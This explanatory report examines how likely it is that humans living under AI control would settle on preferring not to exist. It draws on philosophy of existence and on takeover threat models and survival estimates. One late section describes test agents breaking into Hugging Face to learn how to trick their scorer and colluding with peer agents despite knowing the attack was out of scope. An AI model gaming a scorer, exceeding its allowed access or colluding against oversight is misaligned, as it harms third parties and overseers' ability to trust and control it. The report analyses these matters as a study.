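# Would humans in an AI-dominated future prefer not to exist, and how likely is that?

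## What does the question ask, and about which futures?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, planning or scientific research. Some researchers expect these systems to eventually outperform people at nearly all such work, and worry that control over economies, armies and governments could then pass from people to machines. Most writing on that prospect is about whether humanity would survive it. Sotala and Gloor (2017) observed in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that earlier authors had mostly treated extinction as the worst case, even though people readily accept that an individual can meet a fate worse than death.

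Suppose AI systems came to hold power and some people lived on. Those people might value their lives, tolerate them, or strongly prefer not to exist. This report asks how probable the last outcome is. A person strongly prefers not to exist if they understand their situation and have reached a settled judgement that having no further life would be clearly better for them than the life they have. Neither a spell of misery nor regret that humans lost control meets this standard.

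The question is about hypothetical lives, and no answer to it gives anyone a reason to end their life now. For readers who find the subject distressing, talking to someone they trust or contacting a crisis line can help.

### When does AI dominate?

An AI-dominated future is one in which AI systems, not humans, hold effective power over how the world goes, and at least some humans are alive. Vinding (2022), in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, points out that "dominated by" can mean anything from "mostly in power" to "absolutely in power". An AI system that is mostly in power could have about as much power as a democratic government has in its own country. One that is absolutely in power would be limited only by physics, and even the government of North Korea has far less power than that. Vinding also distinguishes how much power an AI system has from how it uses that power, since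 a system with near-total control could still rule gently and one with much less could be brutal.

The definition concerns only the amount of control, and the word "effective" marks the threshold. If voters can still dismiss an AI administration, humans have the final say and the future is not AI-dominated. A future in which a small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else is not AI-dominated either, however miserable the result. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, includes such a future among its five and calls it "AI-Dystopia". In it, surveillance spreads, a tiny elite grows rich, and people lose the ability to refuse or subvert orders, but AI remains a tool.

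The meaning of "AI" is almost as flexible. Vinding lists machine-learning software, brain emulations (computer simulations of human brains), and humans who stay in power while implants and gene technologies gradually make their own intelligence mostly artificial. The last case falls outside the definition because humans never hand over power. Emulations are harder to classify because one could reasonably call them human. The literature on AI risk is mostly about software. Vinding adds that different AI systems might govern different places in different ways. One AI-dominated future could therefore contain both people who live very well and people who live terribly, which matters when counting outcomes.

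### Takeover and gradual disempowerment

AI could come to dominate by two broad routes. The first is takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (those whose goals differ from what their developers intended) seize effectively all power against the developers' intentions. The philosopher Bales (2024) lays out the usual argument in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Developers will probably build some systems that choose actions to promote a goal. Money, resources and technology help with almost any goal, so many such systems will try to acquire them. They might succeed if they are numerous, more capable than people, and already at work inside armies and economies. Nobody has solved the technical problem of ensuring that their goals include respect for human flourishing. Bales does not endorse the conclusion. He calls the existing arguments for the strongest premises speculative and guesses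 that AI will not seek power insatiably.

In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step, without a seizure of power, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that these systems serve people partly because the systems cannot run without them. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does that work, the money no longer goes mainly to workers. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, much as a government funded by oil revenue does today. The losses also compound, because companies can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public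 opinion, and people who depend on state support have little leverage over the state.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let this happen. He complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects mobilisation, conflict and reversals instead. His complaint is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that competitive pressure will displace those who hold out, and that AI-run security forces could stop unrest before it matters. These are reasons why resistance might fail, but they don't show how often it would. Jedlička doesn't estimate this either, and describes his historical analogies as mainly heuristic. If he is right that serious conflict is likely, the effect on the present question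 could go either way, because people might win and keep power, or lose and then live under AI systems that have learned to treat them as a threat.

The route to an AI-dominated future does not determine how people live in it. Bales distinguishes three things that "disempowerment" can mean. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a flourishing life, including food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. Only disenfranchisement is part of what "AI-dominated future" means. Bales imagines humans who keep most of Earth while AI systems run a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Those humans have no say in how the wider civilisation develops, but they may still live well. Whether people would rather not exist presumably depends much more on incapacitation and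 the harsher forms of domination than on disenfranchisement.

### Five scenarios

This section sorts AI-dominated futures by what the AI systems do with people. Earlier classifications often include people's reactions as well. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI enforces strict rules and most people think this is a good thing. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. These descriptions assume how people would react, which is what this report is trying to estimate. The five scenarios below leave the reaction open as far as possible.

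In *generous care*, AI holds power and gives people long, rich and largely self-directed lives. An example is Aaronson and Barak's "Singularia", where AIs behave like benevolent gods and supply unlimited abundance.

In *light custody*, people are safe and have enough to eat, but they are confined or restricted and have no say over the wider world. This is like Tegmark's zoo scenario, except that it doesn't assume people lament their fate. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay prosperous while their influence shrinks. That could turn out as light custody or as generous care, depending on how much freedom people keep in their own affairs.

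In *neglect*, AI neither kills people nor provides for them, and they live with whatever its activity leaves. Kulveit and colleagues call one version of this "absolute disempowerment", in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and the supply chains that deliver human necessities disappear. Neglect need not look like ordinary destitution, because, as they note, some goods might stay cheap, including virtual entertainment and drugs that produce pleasant states of mind.

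In *use*, AI keeps people because they serve one of its goals, such as providing labour, taking part in research or fulfilling a badly specified instruction to keep people smiling. Use need not be cruel. Bales points out that an AI system could grow rich and hire people, which might even improve their lives. He worries more about systems whose goals cover vast scales and long periods, since these would have a reason to extract as much work as possible.

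In *hostile treatment*, AI harms people on purpose, for example to carry out a threat in a conflict. Sotala and Gloor mention an AI that mistreats minds, or threatens to, to blackmail other agents. They are discussing simulated minds, but a threat against living people would work the same way.

These categories have soft edges. A world can also pass from one to another, or hold several at once in different regions.

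### Extinction, lost potential and s-risk

People easily confuse this question with more widely studied ones, such as whether AI will kill everyone. In "Paperclipalypse", the worst of Aaronson and Barak's worlds, AI systems are hostile or indifferent to humans and humanity dies out. Nobody is left to hold any preference, so that future is not AI-dominated in the sense defined above, and it adds nothing to the probability this report asks about. Someone could consistently think that extinction is very likely but any survivors would be glad to be alive, or that AI will almost certainly keep people alive but they will wish it had not. Published estimates of "existential risk" need particular care because the term usually covers permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

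A second related but distinct question is whether the future will fall short of what it could have been. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. They argue that even this could miss most of the achievable value. On some moral views, for instance, a galaxy of flourishing lives would be worth billions of times more than a civilisation confined to one solar system. If AI systems ran this common-sense utopia, it would fall far short of its potential on those views, but hardly anyone in it would prefer not to exist.

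If they are right that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, then by their measure of value one should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction over a guarantee of any one of many truly wonderful futures. This compares the value of whole futures, and it does not imply that anyone living in the wonderful future would be better off with no life.

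The third related concept is s-risk, the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has occurred on Earth. It is the easiest to separate from the question of whether humans would prefer not to exist, because the sufferers need not be human. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI built to care only about humans. It might create vast numbers of digital workers that can feel pain, if pain turned out to be an efficient way to control them, and it would be indifferent to their suffering. The humans could meanwhile be generously cared for and happy to be alive, even though an s-risk had come true. Conversely, if a few hundred thousand people survived under neglect and nearly all of them preferred not to exist, this would be dreadful for them, but the total suffering would be far below the astronomical scale that an s-risk requires.

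Sotala and Gloor define one outcome closer to this question, a "net suffering outcome", in which more people have lives filled mostly with suffering than with happiness. But the definition depends on how people feel, not on whether they would prefer not to exist, and a person in constant pain may still want to live.

### Three probabilities

"How likely is it?" has at least three readings, and their answers can be very different. Here, D is the event that an AI-dominated future comes about, F is the fraction of people living in that future who strongly prefer not to exist, and the vertical bar means "given that".

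- P(one | D) is the probability that a randomly chosen person in an AI-dominated future has the preference. It equals the average of F over all such futures, with each future weighted by its probability.
- P(most | D) is the probability that most people in an AI-dominated future have the preference, that is, that F is greater than one half.
- P(D and most) is the probability that an AI-dominated future comes about and most people in it have the preference. It equals P(D) × P(most | D).

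The distinction matters because the risk to a single person can stay the same while the chance that most of a society would prefer not to exist changes. Suppose that in every possible AI-dominated future exactly a tenth of the people have this preference. Then P(one | D) is 10% and P(most | D) is zero. If instead everybody has it in one future out of ten and nobody has it in the other nine, both probabilities are 10%. P(most | D) can never be more than twice P(one | D), because a future where most people have the preference adds more than half of its own probability to P(one | D).

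P(D and most) can be much smaller than P(most | D). If P(D) were 40% and P(most | D) were 5%, P(D and most) would be 2%. Someone who quotes 5% and someone who quotes 2% may therefore hold the same views. P(D) also grows with the time allowed, so estimates of P(D and most) need a deadline, such as the end of the century, to be comparable.

F covers everyone who lives under AI control, over the whole period, so a terrible first generation followed by many contented ones gives a low value. "Randomly chosen" means drawing a future first and then a person within it. Drawing instead from the combined population of all possible futures would give more weight to populous futures. If AI systems that treat people well also let them multiply, while neglect leaves few survivors, this method would give a lower figure than P(one | D), perhaps much lower.

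## What does it mean to prefer not to exist?

The fraction F depends on who counts as preferring not to exist, and that phrase covers two different wishes. In the Bible, Job loses his children and his wealth, curses the day of his birth, and wishes he had never lived. Someone near the end of a painful illness may wish only to avoid the last few weeks, and still be glad of the seventy years before them.

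A person can wish never to have existed without wishing to stop existing now, and vice versa. *Five Tests for What Makes a Life Worth Living* (Smuts, 2013) discusses the philosopher Saul Smilansky's example of a cancer survivor who finds her life worth living now, but thinks it would have been better never to have existed because her past suffering was so intense. People who lived through a violent AI takeover and then received generous care could feel the same way.

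### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

The philosopher David Benatar relies on this distinction in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), where he points out that "a life worth living" can mean a life worth starting or a life worth continuing. He applies very different standards to each. Many people think it better not to create a child who will lack a limb, but hardly anyone thinks that a person without a limb would be better off dead. Benatar argues that this is because someone who already exists normally has an interest in continuing to exist, which only something very bad can outweigh. Smuts draws the distinction more simply, saying that a life is worth starting if it is worth living as a whole, and worth continuing if the period ahead is worth living.

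Benatar also argues that no life is worth starting. *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012) restates his argument, which compares a scenario where a person exists with one where that person never exists.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

The entries in the right-hand column are comparative. Absent pain is "good", meaning better than the pain X would have had. Absent pleasure is "not bad", meaning no worse than the pleasure X would have had, because nobody is there to miss it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, even if the life is blissful except for a single pinprick.

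He defends this asymmetry as the best explanation of four common judgements:

- People have a duty not to create someone who would be miserable, but no duty to create someone who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not strange to avoid having one because it would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they created it, but nobody can regret staying childless for the sake of a happy child who never existed.
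- It makes sense to be sad about strangers who suffer far away, but not about the happy people missing from uninhabited planets.

David Spurrett replies that many people reject the first judgement, since religious believers and nationalists often regard having children as a duty. Benatar fairly answers that these are duties to God or the nation, not to the child. Rivka Weinberg explains the judgement differently. She argues that only people who exist at some point have interests, so creating a miserable person sets back someone's interests, while failing to create a happy person sets back nobody's. Benatar objects that she considers only what happens when someone breaks the supposed duty. When people keep it, the opposite holds, because avoiding a miserable life benefits nobody who exists, whereas creating a happy life does benefit somebody. So Weinberg needs an extra premise, perhaps that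 an act is wrong only if it has a victim. Anyone who holds that fairly ordinary view can accept the first judgement without Benatar's asymmetry.

Thaddeus Metz objects that even if all four entries in the table are correct, nothing follows without knowing how large the goods and harms are. Benatar is right that his conclusion follows regardless of their size, given what he means by "not bad". But this shows how much his argument depends on the bottom-right entry. Someone who cannot believe the pinprick result has good reason to think that the absence of pleasure can be worse than its presence.

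Other critics target the distinction between starting a life and continuing one. Benatar also argues that human lives are far worse than people realise. Harman (2009), in a critical study of his book, and McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett, in *Better No Longer to Be*, argue that anyone who accepts his premises must also think that lives aren't worth continuing, which Benatar denies. Leak (2026), in *Utilitas*, discusses his possible replies, that death takes away whatever good lay ahead and that the annihilation of a person may be bad in itself. Leak also notes that if anti-natalism (the view that people should not have children) did lead to such a conclusion, that might be a reason to reject it.

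Benatar's argument is useful here mainly for deciding whether "preferring not to exist" should mean wishing never to have lived or wishing not to go on living. If Benatar is right, everyone who understands their situation ought to wish never to have lived, however happy their society is. We could then learn nothing about AI from a probability near 100%. Asking whether people would wish not to go on living is a much better way to distinguish good futures from bad ones.

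### Can it be worse for someone to exist than never to have existed?

Comparisons with never having existed also face a more basic difficulty. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, denies that such comparisons can be true of anyone. For an imaginary person, Ana, his argument goes:

1. Suppose it is worse for Ana to exist than never to have existed.
2. Then, if she had never existed, that would have been better for her.
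3. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Ana for anything to be better for.
4. So it cannot be worse for Ana to exist than never to have existed.

Broome was arguing against the claim that living can be *better* for someone than never having lived. *The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) notes that his reasoning applies equally to the claim that living can be worse. If the reasoning is right, even a life of unbroken agony would be no worse for Ana than never having existed.

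They illustrate a problem with this conclusion by comparing two futures. The same number of people will be born in each, but they will be different people, with excellent lives in one future and hellish lives in the other. People alive today do equally well in both. Many philosophers find it plausible that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Combined with Broome's conclusion, this principle implies that the excellent future is no better than the hellish one, which is absurd. Most philosophers respond by giving up the principle, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz keep it and reject Broome's conclusion.

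Parfit (1984) takes a middle position in Appendix G of *Reasons and Persons*. He thinks causing someone to exist can be *good* for them, though it cannot be *better* for them, because never existing would not have been worse for anyone. A life can be "better than nothing" or "worse than nothing" because of what it contains, whether or not we can say how the person would have fared without existing. Someone dying painfully may judge the rest of their life to be worse than nothing without first imagining what it is like to be dead. Parfit argues that if this judgement makes sense for the last part of a life, it makes sense for a whole one. He adds that if saving a baby just after its life has begun can benefit that person, we need not deny that starting the life benefited them too.

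Bykvist (2007) agrees with Broome. He argues that if a life were exactly as good for someone as not existing, the person would have to be equally well off either way. But a person who does not exist has no level of well-being, not even zero.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that nonexistent people have no level of well-being, but they reject step 2 of Broome's argument. "Worse for" is a relation between two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist whether or not they come about, and the relation can hold as long as the person exists. Because Ana exists, existing can be worse for her than not existing. If she had never existed, she would have been missing from the relation, so neither state would have been better for her. Step 2 seems obvious only because the person exists in both states in everyday comparisons.

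They still need to explain what "worse for Ana" means if it does not mean that she has less well-being. They suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Ana. One outcome is worse for her than another if the angel would prefer the other for her sake, and the angel would rather she had no life than one with negative well-being. They admit this explanation may be circular, because "for her sake" might just mean "caring only about what is better for her".

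*Being and Well-Being* (Bykvist 2015) tries to repair Broome's argument by asking whether a state of affairs could *make things* better for someone, rather than whether it would be better for them if it came about. *Comparing existence and non-existence* (Greaves and Cusbert 2021) argues that basic metaphysics doesn't settle whether existence can be better or worse for someone than non-existence.

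Preferring an outcome does not require having preferences in that outcome. Ana exists now, so she can prefer a history of the world without her to the actual one, even if she would have no preferences or well-being in that history. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report that Broome accepts this point. They also report that Bykvist accepts that step 2 has no counterpart for preferences, because someone who prefers A to B would not necessarily still have that preference if B came about. Similarly, a writer can want her executor to destroy her drafts after her death, although by then she won't want anything.

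If someone wishes only to stop living, even the comparison of value is easier. We can compare a life that ends at sixty with the same life plus twenty more years of severe suffering. The person exists in both cases, so Broome's argument doesn't apply. The comparison still works even though the dead have no well-being. As Parfit points out, if a benefit always had to make the person better off than they would otherwise be at that time, saving a life would never benefit the person saved.

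### Categorical desires

Whether people want to go on living depends on more than their comfort. Many desires assume that one will be alive. People want food, warmth and pain relief for as long as they are around, but wanting a warm room tomorrow isn't by itself a reason to be alive tomorrow. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams contrasts such desires with *categorical desires*, which give a person a reason to go on living and are not conditional on being alive. Typical examples are wanting to see one's children grow up or to finish a book. Williams imagines a person who considers what lies ahead and decides whether to undergo it. If he decides to go on, some desire has settled whether he will be alive, so that desire cannot itself assume that he will be.

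The essay takes its title from Elina Makropulos, a fictional woman whom an elixir keeps at the age of 42 for three hundred years. By the end, she is bored and indifferent to everything. Williams concludes that anyone who lived forever would eventually lose their categorical desires, and that it would be better to die before that happened. Hauskeller (2021) defends the argument in *When Death Comes Too Late* but acknowledges that most critics have rejected it. If Williams is right, very long lives could turn out badly even under generous care. However, his argument seems to assume that people have a fixed set of interests to exhaust, whereas someone could take up astronomy at 200 and gain new reasons to go on living.

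A person can have either comfort or categorical desires without the other, well before reaching 300. A man in light custody might enjoy good food, films and pleasant company when they come, but have nothing he wants to be around for. He may still not prefer non-existence, since lacking a reason to go on is different from having a reason to stop, and pleasant days might be enough to make him glad of the next one. A woman who lives under neglect, often hungry and in chronic pain, might be determined to bring up her daughter. She would suffer far more than he does but have a much stronger wish to go on.

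Her case also shows why a strong preference for non-existence has to be about what is better *for the person*. She might think the years ahead will be worse for her than not existing, and that she is living only for her daughter's sake. If this is her settled and informed judgement, she counts as having a strong preference for non-existence, even though she wants to live, all things considered. If she instead thinks raising her daughter makes her own life good enough, she does not count. This result is awkward, but the alternative is to treat a life as good for someone merely because other people depend on her.

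### Four tests

There are at least four ways to decide whether someone prefers not to exist: by a momentary wish, by a settled wish, by a wish they would still have if fully informed, or by an outsider's judgment that their life is not worth living. The same person can meet some of these tests and fail others. For example, a captive in light custody might have a comfortable house, good medical care and friends nearby, but bitterly resent that an AI system stops her from leaving the compound.

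A captive lies awake on the anniversary of her capture and wishes that she did not exist, but the wish is gone by breakfast. If a momentary wish is enough, she counts as preferring not to exist, and so do many people in good societies who go through a terrible night or month. Smuts gives the example of a depressed adolescent who mistakenly thinks her life is not worth living because her boyfriend of two weeks has left her. People's feelings in a crisis are poor evidence of what their lives are like or will be like.

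A *settled* wish persists through good and bad moods over a long period. It must also be a wish for no life, not just for a better one. The captive's resentment shows that she prefers freedom to captivity, but not that she prefers no life to captivity. She could consistently rank freedom first, captivity second and no life last, as many prisoners presumably do. She meets this test only if she consistently ranks captivity below no life.

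Even if she does, her wish could rest on a false belief, such as that her brother died during the takeover or that the AI system will soon separate her from her friends. To pass the test of *full information*, she would still have to prefer having no more life if she knew that her brother was alive, that her friends would stay, and what the coming years of confinement would be like. Smuts doubts that information is always enough to correct a person's judgement. The adolescent might know that she will be happy later and not care about it now. Requiring the wish to be settled as well removes much of this problem, since her indifference to her future will probably pass.

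The final possibility is to ignore what the captive thinks and rely on an *outsider's verdict*. Smuts favours a test in which a life is worth living if a benevolent caretaker who foresaw all of it would allow the person to live it. He applies this to whole lives, and his standard includes moral worth, so a supremely happy Hitler would fail. For the present question, the outsider would have to consider only the captive's own good in the years ahead. An outsider who cared mostly about health, pleasure and friendship would probably judge her life worth continuing, whatever she says. One who thought liberty essential might disagree, even if the captive grew to like the compound. Smuts accepts that the caretaker's verdict sometimes depends on a prior theory of what makes life worthwhile. A practical worry is that, in an AI-dominated future, the best-informed outsider might well be the AI system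 holding her captive.

### The standard and its costs

A strong preference for non-existence, as defined at the outset, is a wish about the life ahead that is both settled and informed. The captive's wish must therefore meet both conditions. The word "clearly" in the definition also excludes borderline cases, which are probably common. Smuts allows for an indeterminate group of lives that are neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Under this standard, people judge their own lives, but wishes that come from a bad night or a false belief don't count. The standard concerns only what a person judges to be good for them, and it does not imply that they should act on that judgement.

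Under this standard, F would understate how many people have lives that are bad for them. Infants, and adults who cannot form such a judgement, never meet the standard, however badly they suffer. Neither do people whom an AI system deceives about their situation, including contented people who would be horrified to learn the truth. An AI system might also shape what people want, in which case even a settled and informed judgement could be poor evidence of what is good for them.

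Finally, it is hard to measure how many people meet this standard. A survey records only what people say on one day, with the information they have. Passing low moods would make the count too high, while deception, or fear of what the system in charge might do with the answers, would make it too low.

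## Would people be alive after AI took control, and on what terms?

People can prefer not to exist only if they are alive, and some researchers expect an AI takeover to kill everyone. Others think that at least some people would probably survive. The two groups disagree mostly about whether the AI systems in charge would care about people even slightly, which would also affect how any survivors lived.

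### Would an indifferent AI kill everyone?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, argues for the likelihood of extinction in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He imagines an AI that is completely indifferent to people and has goals that more energy and matter would help it achieve. He recalls, without rechecking the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun holds vastly more energy, but he argues that the AI would take both, as long as harvesting the biosphere yielded more energy than it used. Even if the AI left living things alone, enclosing the Sun to capture its output would freeze the Earth.

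He adds that people who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks the first would find it easier to kill people than to monitor them well enough to prevent this. Some object that people still keep horses. He answers that the horse population fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around would spare them too, but he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of alignment, which is giving AI systems the goals their developers intend.

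The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by not sparing people. He guesses between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it. Most of what the AI would lose by sparing people comes from growing more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, which he expects would delay it by closer to a month than a year. During a delay, the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, but this happens over billions of years, so a month makes very little difference.

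If keeping people alive would take so few resources, even a faint wish for them to live would be reason enough to do it. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than this on things like protecting the environment and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He finds it hard to see how anyone could be confident that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that built it.

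Soares answered that his essay was only about a truly indifferent AI. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build its own improved version of them. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

Christiano still thinks a takeover could easily kill billions of people. If several AI systems were fighting one another, a lead of a few days could win one of them a much larger share of everything. Each system would therefore give up a lot by taking the time to spare people, even though the systems as a group would give up little. He considered such a conflict the most likely way for humanity to die out after a takeover. A relatively weak AI might also kill people because it could not otherwise be sure of defeating them.

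### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that if misaligned AI systems take over, about 50% of living people would die, on average across the possible outcomes. He puts the chance of human extinction in a takeover at about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

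Greenblatt first considers the risk that AI systems building factories and power plants as fast as they can might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. This would kill everyone unless the AI systems had some reason to prevent it. He thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. They might care a little about people, or they might expect something in return from others who do, such as aliens they meet later. He also includes "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because they predict that the other will do the same.

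A small motivation to save people might not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay matters greatly to it, or it might be in a race with other AI systems. It might also never get round to saving people, much as human organisations neglect small, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt gives these obstacles a combined probability of 20%. The chance that a small motivation exists and suffices is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which he rounds to 70%.

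He then allows a 30% chance of a large motivation, meaning one that gets more than a thousandth of the AI's concern. A motivation that large would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers their probability from 20% to 15%, and the result rises to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. It rises a little more because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

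The takeover itself could also be deadly. A small motivation to keep people alive would not help much then, because killing them might decide whether the AI wins. But the AI might need human allies for a while, and killing fewer people might provoke less resistance. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are unlikely to actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

| Cause of death, given takeover | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
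|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| The takeover itself (if expansion does not kill everyone) | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |
| A wish to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances he gives for extinction after a takeover add up to 24%, or about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that around 35% of people die. That adds 0.75 × 0.35 = 26% to the expected death toll, bringing it to about half of everyone alive.

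His unusually broad definition of death includes changing someone without their consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, such as rewiring their brain so that they approve of the AI. Such a person is still alive in the ordinary sense, so some futures he counts as extinction could be full of altered people. He also notes that survivors might suffer fates as bad as death or worse, so his estimate that half of people survive doesn't mean that half would be glad to have survived.

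### How likely is slight concern?

This estimate depends most on the 85% figure. One reader, commenting on the notes for Redwood Research, accepted the structure of the argument but put this figure at no more than 10–15%. The reader assigned about 1% to AI systems acquiring suitable preferences in training, 1% to acausal trade with humans elsewhere who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to aliens. At 15%, Greenblatt's first calculation becomes 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. If the AI wanted to expand quickly, industrial expansion would then kill most people in nearly nine out of ten takeovers.

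The reader gives training only 1% because the right kind of concern is hard to produce. Developers skilled enough to make an AI keep caring about people after it becomes superintelligent would probably have been skilled enough to prevent a takeover. The reader is similarly doubtful about aliens, because they would have to care about humans in particular and not be just as happy with a trillion other contented beings.

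The argument about training is weaker if alignment can partly succeed. Human conquerors have often wanted power over people without wanting them all dead, and an AI's goals could be mixed in the same way. Christiano argues that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures, even though evolution was not directed at making humans kind. Developers train AI systems to imitate humans and reward them for seeming kind, so he sees no good reason to expect these systems to be a million times less kind. Soares replies that human kindness depended on many accidents of evolution, and that most of the many ways to "care" about weaker creatures would not keep them alive and well. Both have little evidence, since humans are the only example of a species with this much power. One example seems too little to justify 85%, but it also makes a figure as low as 1% hard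 to defend.

Another objection is that an AI could care slightly about people without being willing to spend even a small share of its resources on them. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how people might live under superintelligent AI, about four billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. An AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer four more galaxies to humans. Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up the billionth. This answers the objection but makes the 85% harder to accept, because a weak preference for having people around would no longer count as slight concern.

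The dispute over survival matters less for P(one | D) and P(most | D) than one might expect, because D includes only futures in which someone is alive. If Soares is right that indifferent AI systems kill everyone, most survivors of a takeover will live under systems that have some reason to keep them alive. That is encouraging if the reason is concern for their welfare, but an AI might also keep people alive because they are useful to it.

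### What the systems of 2026 show

Existing AI systems provide some evidence about how AI treats people who are in its way. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the same researcher mentioned earlier.

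Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and did not find that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, but over 90% of those active on their shared message board at the time quickly joined in. They thought it would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. So the agents showed something like concern for others, but mainly for other agents.

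This looks a lot like the scenario in Soares's argument, where people are harmed as a by-product of an AI pursuing something else. But it is weak evidence against Christiano and Greenblatt. Sparing Hugging Face would have meant giving up a promising way to achieve the agents' main goal, whereas sparing humanity after a takeover might take a billionth of an AI's resources. The incident is more relevant to deaths during a takeover, when concern for people could keep the AI from winning. Even then, the comparison is loose, because no lives were at stake and the agents were trying to pass a test.

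The findings are also open to doubt. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had far too many records to read by hand. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have caught it. The same article quotes Cotra as saying that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is alarming, but it is little evidence of what AI systems would do with people after taking control.

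### What would slight concern buy?

An AI that cares just enough to keep people alive might not give them good lives. Greenblatt ranks three ways of sparing people by the resources they require. Preserving the Earth takes the most, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry destroys the oceans and the biosphere takes less. Scanning people's brains and running them as emulations, or "uploads", takes the least, and might take around a trillionth. An AI that cares very little might therefore choose shelters or uploads. People in shelters would be in light custody. Uploads could have far more room and comfort, but many people would regard scanning as death, and an AI could store the scans and never run them.

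The reader who disputed Greenblatt's 85% gives an example of how an AI could value people's survival but little else about them. Suppose an AI's goals assign −1 to killing a person, +10 to whatever humans would do with a star, and +1,000 to whatever the AI would do with the same star. Killing eight billion people would score −8 billion, so the AI would rather give up eight million stars than kill them. But it wouldn't give them a single star for their own projects, because that would lower its score by 990. The survivors would get only what they needed to stay alive, and perhaps to be happy.

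Soares likewise wrote, in response to Greenblatt, that superintelligence acting against human wishes would at best leave humanity as something like zoo animals. He also expects an AI's weak preferences about humans to become distorted. For example, an AI that wants to satisfy people's preferences might grant whatever they wish for. Perhaps only the most careful people would avoid wishing themselves into ruin. Others might agree to each of a long series of changes and become something they would originally have found horrifying. While arguing with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. Christiano finds this too pessimistic. He thinks that if people tried to help a weaker species and it hated the help, they would ask what it wanted and try something else. An AI that cared about people's preferences could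 do the same.

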